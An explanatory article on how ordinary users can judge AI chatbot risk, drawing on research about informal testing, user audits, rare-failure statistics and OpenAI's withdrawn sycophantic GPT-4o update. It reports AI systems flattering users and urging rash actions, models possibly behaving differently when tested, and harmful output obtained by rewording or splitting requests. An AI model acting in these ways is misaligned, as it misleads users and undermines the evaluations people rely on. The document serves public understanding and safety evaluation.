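# Is everyday AI use dangerous? How to tell a useful tool from a risky one

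## What "dangerous" means for an AI product in daily use

Consumer AI products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, write and edit text, and increasingly carry out tasks using a user's accounts. OpenAI said in December 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). This is OpenAI's own count and covers only ChatGPT. Most of these people have also come across warnings that AI is dangerous, and it is not obvious how those warnings apply to a program that helps them write a letter.

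"Is it dangerous?" is hard to answer partly because it combines three questions. The first, about personal risk, is whether your own use could hurt you or someone you affect, such as a child, a patient or a client. The second, about misuse by others, is whether a stranger could do serious harm with the same model, for example by writing malicious software or getting help with a weapon. The third, about AI development, is whether building ever stronger systems endangers the public, including people who never use a chatbot.

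An AI product can pose a risk to society without being risky for the person using it, or the reverse. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped produce. That possibility did not make it riskier to ask one of those models for a packing list. A companion app may be bad for the person who talks to it even if its model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon.

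Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use matches the question about misuse by others. Personal risk falls under both of the other headings. They class invented facts and misleading advice as malfunctions, and the weakening of people's judgement through reliance on AI as a systemic risk. A user who looks up "AI risk" will therefore find the material relevant to them scattered among chapters on cyberattacks and the labour market.

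What follows is mainly about personal risk, the part a user can investigate and act on. Misuse by others is also relevant because it is a main concern of the formal tests that laboratories and government institutes run, including those tied to capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a developer has promised stronger protections). Anyone reading the results needs to know which risk the testers were examining. Misuse can also target ordinary users directly, for example when a scammer sends them an AI-written email.

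### Hazard, harm and risk

Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Harm is the injury or loss itself. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and in the simplest version one multiplies them:

risk = likelihood × severity

A bottle of bleach is a hazard in any house, but the risk depends on whether a toddler lives there and whether the cupboard has a lock.

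With advice from an AI product, it helps to break the likelihood down further. The answer has to be wrong, the user has to miss the mistake, and acting on it has to do damage:

likelihood of harm = P(error) × P(user misses it, given an error) × P(damage, given a missed error)

Some invented numbers show why the middle term matters. Suppose a program gets one answer in 100 wrong, in both cooking and medicine. If a cook catches 95 of every 100 mistakes, one mistake gets through in every 2,000 answers. If a parent asking about medicine catches only 20 of every 100, one gets through in every 125 answers. The parent misses 16 times as many mistakes, even though the program's error rate is the same. This comparison doesn't include how bad each mistake would be.

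An AI product can also harm many people even when the risk to each user is small. If one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users came to harm in a given week, 1,200 people would be harmed, and hardly any other user would know one of them. Someone can therefore be right that AI has never hurt them or anyone they know, even if it has hurt a lot of people.

### What a user is judging

People use "the AI" to mean a model, a product or an agent. A model is the trained network that produces the output. A product is what the user interacts with, and it combines a model with instructions, safeguards, memory, tools and an interface. An agent is a product that takes actions, such as sending email or running code, as well as answering.

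An AI product does not always run on a single model. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents inside ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company has since begun routing different tasks to different models, some of which need less computing power than its top model. Someone who tries a dot for a week may therefore use several models without knowing which one did what. The same model can also be used in a homework helper, a companion app and an agent with access to a bank account.

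A model's capability is what it can do when someone makes it try, while its propensity is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. A safeguard is a measure, such as refusal training or a filter, that keeps users from accessing a capability.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a threatening letter to a neighbour and gets a mild one. The model may be unable to write anything nastier, though that is unlikely. It may tend towards mildness when a request looks like a quarrel between neighbours, or a filter may have blocked a first version. How far one can rely on the chatbot to stay mild depends on which explanation is right. A tendency may change with the situation, and safeguards can fail. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

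Informal probing means testing an AI product by using it and judging the answers oneself, without a fixed protocol. A formal capability evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, with set tasks, scoring and a deliberate effort to draw out its full performance. Neither measures what happens to people who use the product. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes studies of those effects from its definition of a capability evaluation because they typically involve human participants and treat the AI's help as an intervention whose effect researchers have to measure.

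### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, for most purposes, nobody can test a model once and declare it safe or unsafe, because whether an output does harm depends on circumstances the model has no access to.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into opening a harmful link or file. A phishing email may tell the recipient that a project deadline is close and that they need to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page rather than in the email, and the model that drafts the email never receives that page. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, in email scanners and lists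 of blocked addresses, which work equally well against emails written by humans.

They extend the argument to disinformation. Even a model that never produced a false statement would be useful to a propagandist, who could have it summarise true news stories accurately and then add the misleading context separately. In research they cite on vaccine hesitancy, true but misleading material on social media had about 50 times the impact of false material. They make a similar argument about biological weapons. In their view, the information was already on the internet, the hard part was obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result, and most questions a would-be attacker might ask would look like ordinary synthetic biology.

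Cullen (2024) replied within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, granting many of the points but objecting to the blanket statement. Cullen argues that some protective measures make sense inside the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that deciding which goes where takes case-by-case judgement. The argument can be extended beyond Cullen's short summary. Some capabilities are hazardous in almost anyone's hands, because they have few legitimate users and the possible harm is enormous. For those, refusing too seldom could contribute to a catastrophe, which is far worse than inconveniencing a handful of researchers by refusing too often.

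This reply has become stronger in biology since 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can now supply expert-level laboratory instructions, which go beyond facts that anyone could look up. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 evidently did not think the internet had made the question irrelevant. But the other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's point is still unresolved, since Bengio and colleagues also find it difficult to say how much material obstacles still hold attackers back.

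The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, whatever the context. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know who has consented. Even so, they call a blanket refusal to generate nudity a worthwhile tradeoff. The reply also weighs wrongful refusals against wrongful help, so the two sides mostly disagree about how many capabilities belong on the list of exceptions.

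The essay is mainly about misuse and leaves aside people who rely too much on flawed medical or legal advice. That exception is the most useful part of the essay for understanding personal risk. The essay says studying models does make sense in such cases, and cites an investigation which found that most models gave wrong answers about an election at high rates. Testers can measure how often a model gets a kind of question wrong, but the consequences of a wrong answer depend on the person who asked, who usually knows far more about their own situation than any tester does.

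### One model, four uses

Four people can use the same model, with the same capabilities, for different purposes. One asks for a dinner recipe. Another, a parent, asks how much of a liquid medicine to give a feverish child. A third gives it permission to write and send emails from their mailbox. A fourth talks to it every night for comfort.

| Use | Severity if it goes wrong | Chance of noticing an error | Reversibility | Length of exposure |
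|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner recipe | Usually a spoiled meal | High | Cook something else | One evening |
| Child's medicine dose | Possibly serious injury | Low without a second source | Poor once the child has swallowed it | Minutes, or days if the doses repeat |
| Write access to a mailbox | From embarrassment to lost money | Low if the agent acts alone | Good for drafts, poor for sent mail | As long as the access lasts |
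| Comfort every night | Uncertain, and different from person to person | Low | Gradual and partial | Months or years |

A recipe from an AI is safe mainly because the cook can usually spot a bad one. If it calls for twelve spoonfuls of salt, the cook will notice the mistake on reading it or at the first mouthful. But some dangers are harder to catch. Nobody can taste the toxin that causes botulism in badly preserved beans, and tasting a dish won't reveal that a guest is allergic to nuts. A request for a recipe can therefore become higher-stakes without looking any different on the screen.

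The parent asking about medicine does not know the right dose, so they are poorly placed to spot a wrong one. The dose depends on the child's weight and the strength of the medicine, and an answer with a misplaced decimal point reads as smoothly as a correct one. Current techniques make such failures less frequent, but Bengio and colleagues judge that they are still too frequent for many high-stakes settings. The parent can easily check the dosing table on the package or call a pharmacist, and that independent check greatly reduces the risk without any change to the model. Questions like this are becoming a normal part of use. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, an OpenAI product lead said in late 2026 that people had moved into health and finance questions over the past year.

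Connecting the mailbox turns a product that answers questions into an agent that can send a bad draft to an employer, and nobody can take back a sent email. Bengio and colleagues rate agents as riskier than chatbots because agents act on their own, which leaves people less opportunity to step in before a failure does damage. Much depends on which actions need the user's approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television the user bought has become cheaper, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request only after the user approves. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that users also confirm every payment a dot makes through ChatGPT's wallet. Approval steps like these give users a chance to catch errors, but only if they read what they are approving, and many people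 will stop reading after fifty correct requests. The damage that remains possible then depends largely on the permissions they granted at the start, which they can inspect without running any test.

The nightly conversations are the hardest of the four to judge because they may contain no errors. Each reply can be kind and reasonable, and any harm would build up over many conversations, as the user gets less practice with difficult people or forms a habit of taking every worry to a listener that nearly always agrees. Researchers use the word sycophancy for agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of people who use companion apps show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. This does not establish that the apps are the cause, since lonely people may use them most, and for other users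 the comfort may simply be good. Users are best placed to notice a change in themselves, but they would probably find nothing wrong if they tested the app on any one evening.

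## What users find when they test a chatbot themselves

People who try out a new chatbot often give it some of their own work and see whether they like the result. AI researchers call this "vibe-testing", and *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studies how people do it. People usually vibe-test to choose between models rather than to find out whether one is dangerous.

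### How people test informally

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers recruited on sites such as X and Reddit, and 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. The survey also asked about benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scored answers. Among those who answered, 86% had come across a model that felt much better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested.

Most respondents tried tasks from their own work (74%) and compared answers from different models (65%). About 45% gave vague instructions to see how the model would respond. About half made up their test prompts (the text a user types in) as they went, and only 10% had a consistent set. Only 39% typically ran the same prompt more than once, although a chatbot can answer a question well on one try and badly on the next.

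The survey respondents were more technical than typical users. Nearly half called themselves AI or machine-learning experts, nearly half had another technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day. The paper describes the remaining three people (6%) as non-technical, but they had chosen "somewhat technical" on the questionnaire. The survey is therefore a decent guide to how enthusiasts choose a coding assistant, but we can learn little from it about how a parent or a pensioner judges a chatbot.

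Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, which helped them define vibe-testing. They chose the comparisons for variety, so the collection can't show how common any habit is. In their definition, testers adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. Testers choose the kind of task, its difficulty, how much background to supply and how strict to make the instructions. One person might ask for an explanation that compares an idea to cooking, while another pastes in a broken program and wants a fix in a set format. When judging the answer, one tester may care most about clarity and another about whether they can paste it straight into their work.

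Safety plays a small part in users' own tests. It shares one of the eleven output dimensions with trustworthiness, and a tester who mentions it may be complaining that the model refused too much. In the survey, 92% chose correctness as one of the qualities that mattered most to them in an answer. Safety was not among the options, so the survey does not show that respondents ignored it. When asked what benchmarks measure badly, 27% chose trustworthiness and safety.

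Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether personal prompts change which model wins. They took 100 short programming problems from each of two benchmarks and had a model rewrite them for four imagined users, from a beginner on a statistics course to an advanced developer. One problem is to write a program that checks whether two numbers differ in a single binary digit. The beginner's version adds a request to explain everything to someone who knows only basic Python. Two models answered each prompt. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, AI judges picked the answer that better suited the imagined user.

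One comparison matched OpenAI's GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same company. The table gives the share of contests that GPT-5.1 won on one of the benchmarks.

| Imagined user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

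GPT-5.1 often gave short answers to the original problems, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like ones, which suited the beginner. Once the beginner's prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 won most of the contests. Neutral rewording made little difference, which suggests that the personal details had an effect beyond the change in wording.

Six graduate students checked these judgements. They mostly agreed with the AI judges about answers to the original problems, but their ratings for the personalised prompts were too few and too inconsistent to confirm the result. Part of the shift may therefore come from biases in the AI judges. The experiment also left out safety and stability. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with other people's tests, because a reviewer who recommends a chatbot has tried it with their own prompts and judged it by their own standards. A reader who asks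 for something else, or words the request differently, may get a noticeably different answer.

### Users who look for harm

Some users look for harm or come across it by accident, and researchers were studying them before ChatGPT existed. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named the practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. In everyday algorithm auditing, people detect, investigate or make sense of a system's harmful behaviour through ordinary use, without needing to know how the system works.

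In one well-known case, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's software cropped it to show only the researcher. Other users posted test pictures of their own, and built on or disputed one another's evidence that the software favoured white faces. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to people using the cropping tool in ways the company's testers had not anticipated.

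Shen and colleagues also describe a product team that spent many months checking image-captioning software for gender and racial bias. After release, the team learned from users that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches", a mistake that would be obvious to anyone who worships in a mosque. They argue that expert testers miss such problems partly because they lack the relevant background, and partly because some problems appear only in real settings that are hard to predict or imitate.

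In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to think aloud while looking for harmful results on Google Images. The researchers began with searches in which they expected to find bias, such as "wedding", which returned few same-sex couples and mostly Western ceremonies. Many participants noticed that disabled people were missing too, which the researchers had not listed.

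Participants then kept a diary for two weeks, and 22 of them sent in 160 reports. They had come across 74 of the cases during ordinary use and found the other 86 by looking for them. The total doesn't measure how common such harm is, because the researchers paid for reports and encouraged people to send in cases they were unsure about.

People's backgrounds and experiences heavily influenced what they found. Most participants mentioned their background, their relationships or things they had seen in the media when they explained what they looked for. A plus-size participant thought about body size when looking at pictures of a "group of people". An Indian participant could tell that the wedding pictures were not accurate for India. A company can't easily reproduce this kind of experience with a small team of testers, which helps explain why users find things that experts do not.

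Each user who tests a system themselves has blind spots. When participants looked at results for "beautiful woman", one concluded that every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Ten participants had trouble telling whether a bias was real, and one said "it was just a feeling". In a group discussion of YouTube's recommendations, participants realised they would need to know the user's age, gender and search history before they could judge whether the system was treating women unfairly.

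More worryingly, a few participants who had no knowledge of their own to compare with the results assumed that the pictures reflected reality. One saw mostly women in the results for an occupation and decided that it must be a predominantly female field. People need knowledge from outside a system to check what it shows them.

DeVos and colleagues note that the grid of pictures in Google Images lets people see a pattern, and exceptions to it, at a glance. A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time. If it recommended lower salaries to women than to men, a woman asking what pay to request would see only one plausible figure, with nothing to compare it to.

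In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues had 17 non-technical people examine Perspective API, software that publishers use to flag abusive comments. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), each person first rated about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". IndieLabel, a program the researchers built, used those ratings to predict how that person would rate a much larger set of comments, then showed them where Perspective API's ratings differed from the predictions. An audit of several topics took about half an hour.

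The participants found the same kinds of problems as earlier expert audits, and some that experts had rarely reported. Lam and colleagues write that the software failed to flag veiled forms of hate and wrongly flagged slurs that the groups they targeted have reclaimed. Participants sometimes disagreed about what counted as an error. Stanford HAI reports that some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others thought it was never acceptable in their community. A developer can't satisfy both groups, and more testing won't settle which is right.

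IndieLabel helps users go somewhat beyond informal probing. Users decide what counts as harmful, and the program predicts how they would judge far more examples than they could read, which makes a pattern easier to establish. The predictions can be wrong, so someone has to read the comments behind a claim. Later tools such as WeAudit are meant to connect users who find problems with the people in industry who could fix them. AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* nevertheless describes user-led discoveries as far too rare, because most people lack the skills, time and resources to investigate systematically.

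### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for mental health.

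Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". Before one update, some of these testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The test results were favourable, and OpenAI launched the update despite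 a few testers' unease.

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. Users soon noticed that it flattered them too much, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the episode.

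OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. In training, a model receives scores for its answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), as quoted in a forum post, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

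The company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It would also consider stopping a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give feedback, and to list known limitations with each update. Simon Willison had criticised the first statement as thin, but he welcomed the longer account and compared it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

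Human judgement gave mixed results. The testers sensed a problem that the offline evaluations missed, but ordinary users in the A/B test preferred the version with the problem. People tend to enjoy being agreed with, at least for a while. A company can learn from a thumbs-up that an answer pleased someone, but not whether that person later regretted following the advice.

The users who complained after the release had some advantages over those in the A/B test. Far more people used the released version, so even if only a small fraction objected, there were many complaints. They could compare examples in public, much as Twitter's users had done with cropped pictures. Many also remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, while somebody who first opened it on 26 April might have taken the flattery for its normal manner.

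The episode doesn't show that testers' hunches are usually right. OpenAI wrote about this update because it went badly, and didn't report there how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Without that number, nobody outside the company can say how much weight a vague feeling deserves. OpenAI could still have investigated the unease before launch, for instance by having the testers find examples of what bothered them and then checking how often the model produced them.

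The OpenAI safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, although the company also checked answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A model could therefore do well on tests of misuse and still give bad advice, such as encouraging someone to make a rash decision by flattering them.

### Which faults a user is likely to find

Users who test a chatbot informally are best at finding faults that occur often, are visible in the answer itself, and concern something they already know about. They will usually notice within a few conversations if a chatbot ignores instructions or flatters everyone. An electrician can catch bad advice about wiring, and a native Welsh speaker can spot a bad Welsh translation. In such cases one bad answer proves that the fault exists, but a rare fault may not appear in dozens of tries, so a good answer proves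 much less.

Users are more likely to catch a chatbot's errors if they ask about a subject they know well, word the same question in several ways, and start a new conversation each time. They can also state a wrong view as their own and see whether the chatbot corrects them. But an electrician who gets ten good answers about wiring has learned little about how well the same chatbot answers questions about tax or medicine.

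Users have a harder time noticing faults that please them, because they have no reason to look for them. Faults that develop slowly, such as a habit of consulting a chatbot before every decision, are also harder to notice, though a friend or relative may see the change first. Unequal treatment is difficult for one person to detect, since it may show only when people with different backgrounds ask the same question and compare the answers.

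Ordinary use reveals almost nothing about abilities the user never tries. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails will not learn whether its model could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers. If they asked and the chatbot refused, they still would not know, because a safeguard may be hiding the ability.

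## How much a small number of harmless answers proves

Twenty harmless answers to 20 questions don't prove that a chatbot is safe, though someone might conclude that they do. Surgeons reasoned in a similar way in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some of them reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication can be absent from a short series and still happen to a later patient. They also explained how to calculate how common such a complication could be, and the same calculation works for harmful chatbot answers.

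### The limit after zero failures

Let p be the failure rate, here the share of answers that are harmful. Each answer is then harmless with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next, the probability that all n answers are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

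(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this limit, fewer than one tester in 20 would see no failures in n tests. For more than about 30 tests, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Harmless answers in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three | Chance that this many tests show a failure if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
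|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 1% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95% |

After twenty harmless answers, therefore, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, or one answer in seven. After a hundred, it could still be as high as about 3%. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a patient losing a limb or dying from a blood vessel injury. The highest plausible rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

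The last column of the table covers a failure that happens once in 1,000 answers. Someone who spends an afternoon running 20 tests has a 2% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance. If the same person then uses the chatbot ten times a day, they will ask 3,650 questions in a year, with a 97% chance of at least one failure and an average of three or four.

The 14% is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists use to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new one reacted. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%, 12 times the old one's.

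But a doctor would probably have expected the two agents to be roughly similar. Winkler and colleagues expressed that expectation as an average rate of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the true rate was below 0.75%. Combining it with the 167 clean results lowered their estimate to about 0.02% and the upper limit to 0.11%.

Someone who has had 20 good recipes from a chatbot can rule out a rate of dangerous recipes above about 14%, but shouldn't expect the next ones to be dangerous that often. Any greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a provider's measurements of real conversations.

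### When test questions differ from later ones

The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions the user will ask later, but few people test that way. About half of the enthusiasts whom Itzhak and colleagues surveyed made up their test prompts as they went, and people tend to invent questions about whatever is on their mind that day.

Suppose 5% of a parent's questions to a chatbot are about medicines, and the chatbot gets 2% of those dangerously wrong but makes no dangerous mistakes about anything else. Its overall failure rate is still 1 in 1,000. If the parent tests it only with recipes and emails, they won't see a failure even after 3,000 tests, whereas about 150 questions about medicines would give them a 95% chance of finding one. So it makes sense to test the kinds of question where a mistake would do the most damage, although 150 is still more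 than most people will try.

The parent also has to recognise a wrong answer. If they catch only 20 of every 100 mistakes about medicine, 20 answers that look fine put an upper limit of 14% on the rate of mistakes they would notice. The true error rate could be five times as high, about 70%.

Test questions also tend to be clearer and more complete than real ones. A parent asking about a feverish child at three in the morning may forget to include the child's weight. Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

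Several questions in one conversation are not independent tests, because the model reads the earlier messages before it writes each answer. Starting a new chat for each question helps.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

Developers have the same problem on a larger scale. A typical test set contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in public use process billions of queries a day. A behaviour too rare to appear in testing can therefore still appear after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures from small tests. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

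Their method starts from the fact that a chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and harmful instructions on another. They call the chance that a prompt produces a specified behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability.

If someone sends one prompt 100 times, each in a new chat, and gets only harmless answers, that prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer is probably below 3%. The test shows very little about any other prompt. If 100 different prompts sent once each all get harmless answers, a similar limit applies to the average chance for prompts of that kind. But one of those 100 could still produce harmful answers half the time and have got a harmless one by luck on its only try.

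Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer. If p_i is the elicitation probability of prompt number i, then:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

Each bracket is the chance that one prompt gets a harmless answer, and multiplying the brackets gives the chance that every prompt does. The table above uses this calculation with the same elicitation probability for every prompt.

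The formula also covers cases where some prompts are riskier than others. If one of 1,000 prompts fails half the time and the other 999 never fail, the aggregate risk is 50%. It is also about 50% if each prompt fails 0.07% of the time. A developer can find and work on the single bad prompt in the first case, but in the second no prompt looks dangerous, and sending any one of them 100 times would produce a failure only about 7% of the time. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to fail.

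To make a forecast, the researchers measure the elicitation probability, p, of every prompt in a small test set and convert each one into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate the size of rare floods, gives reasons to expect the points to lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in, say, 100,000 would reach. Converting that score back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst prompt among 100,000, even though they may have tested only 1,000.

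The researchers tested the method on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 prompts. Forecasts of the risk among 90,000 prompts, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, their forecasts for the worst prompt were that close 72% of the time.

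A factor of ten is a loose standard, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would pass if the true rate were 1 in 100. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because a developer who relies on them could release a model without enough protection. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these forecasts were about the probability of one exact sentence, which researchers can calculate directly if they can see the probabilities the model assigns to words. But real users could get the same harmful information in many wordings, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they generated at least 100 answers to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries.

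An ordinary user can't do any of this. ChatGPT doesn't display the word probabilities, so a user would have to collect 100 answers to each of 900 prompts, or 90,000 answers. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers could send up to 160 messages to that model every three hours. At that rate, collecting the answers would take ten weeks nonstop, and somebody would still have to judge them.

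Even a developer who can run the test has to assume that later prompts will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when later prompts differ, and they point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

### Whether the product stays the same

A user's test applies to the product as it was that day, with that account and in that kind of conversation. Any of these can change without the user doing anything.

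OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o during the model's first year in ChatGPT. One of them, in April 2025, made the model sycophantic. OpenAI had not announced it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The company has since promised to announce even small updates and publishes notes about them, but users who don't read the notes may not realise that the model has changed.

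The changes come often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update to the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026 and the retirement of GPT-4o and several other models three days later. On 5 May the company replaced ChatGPT's default model for everyone (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026). By 24 June it had updated the new default too, according to *ChatGPT Web* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to the site. An update may well make a product safer, but a user who tested ChatGPT in January and still relied on the results in July had evidence only about older models.

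Two people who open ChatGPT on the same day may also get answers from different models. A later OpenAI help page says that people on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna, even when they ask ChatGPT to think harder, while higher plans offer stronger models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* add that some Plus and Pro users may see a different default model from others using the same preset. A friend with an expensive subscription may therefore be recommending a model that the listener can't use.

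The model can also change in the middle of a conversation. When Plus and Go users reached their message limit for GPT-5.5, ChatGPT switched them to a smaller version until the limit reset. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the fallback model for GPT-5.5 Instant, and Tech Dev Notes records that the new one does not appear in the model menu. Someone who tests ChatGPT with ten questions in the morning could be relying on a model they have never tested that afternoon.

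OpenAI also chooses models according to what the user writes. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it described a router, software that chooses which model answers, and said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI said they followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

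This is probably good for people in distress, but it makes testing harder. A user who tests ChatGPT with cheerful questions may never reach the model that would answer them in a crisis. Someone who pretends to be in a crisis may reach that model and then wrongly assume that ordinary questions get equally careful answers.

Memory makes one person's results still harder to apply to someone else. OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 Instant to make more use of what people have already told ChatGPT, and in June 2026 it began extending personalisation improvements to the Free and Go plans. A question that gets a balanced answer on a new account may get a different one after months of conversations about the user's worries and opinions. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

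Long conversations are a more serious problem. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as the number of messages grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Starting a new chat for every test, as advised, makes the tests more independent, but it also means that the tester sees only short conversations, in which the safeguards work best.

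OpenAI has since reported that an updated version of GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer and more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. This is the company's own figure, and it still allows for failures in up to one in 20 such conversations.

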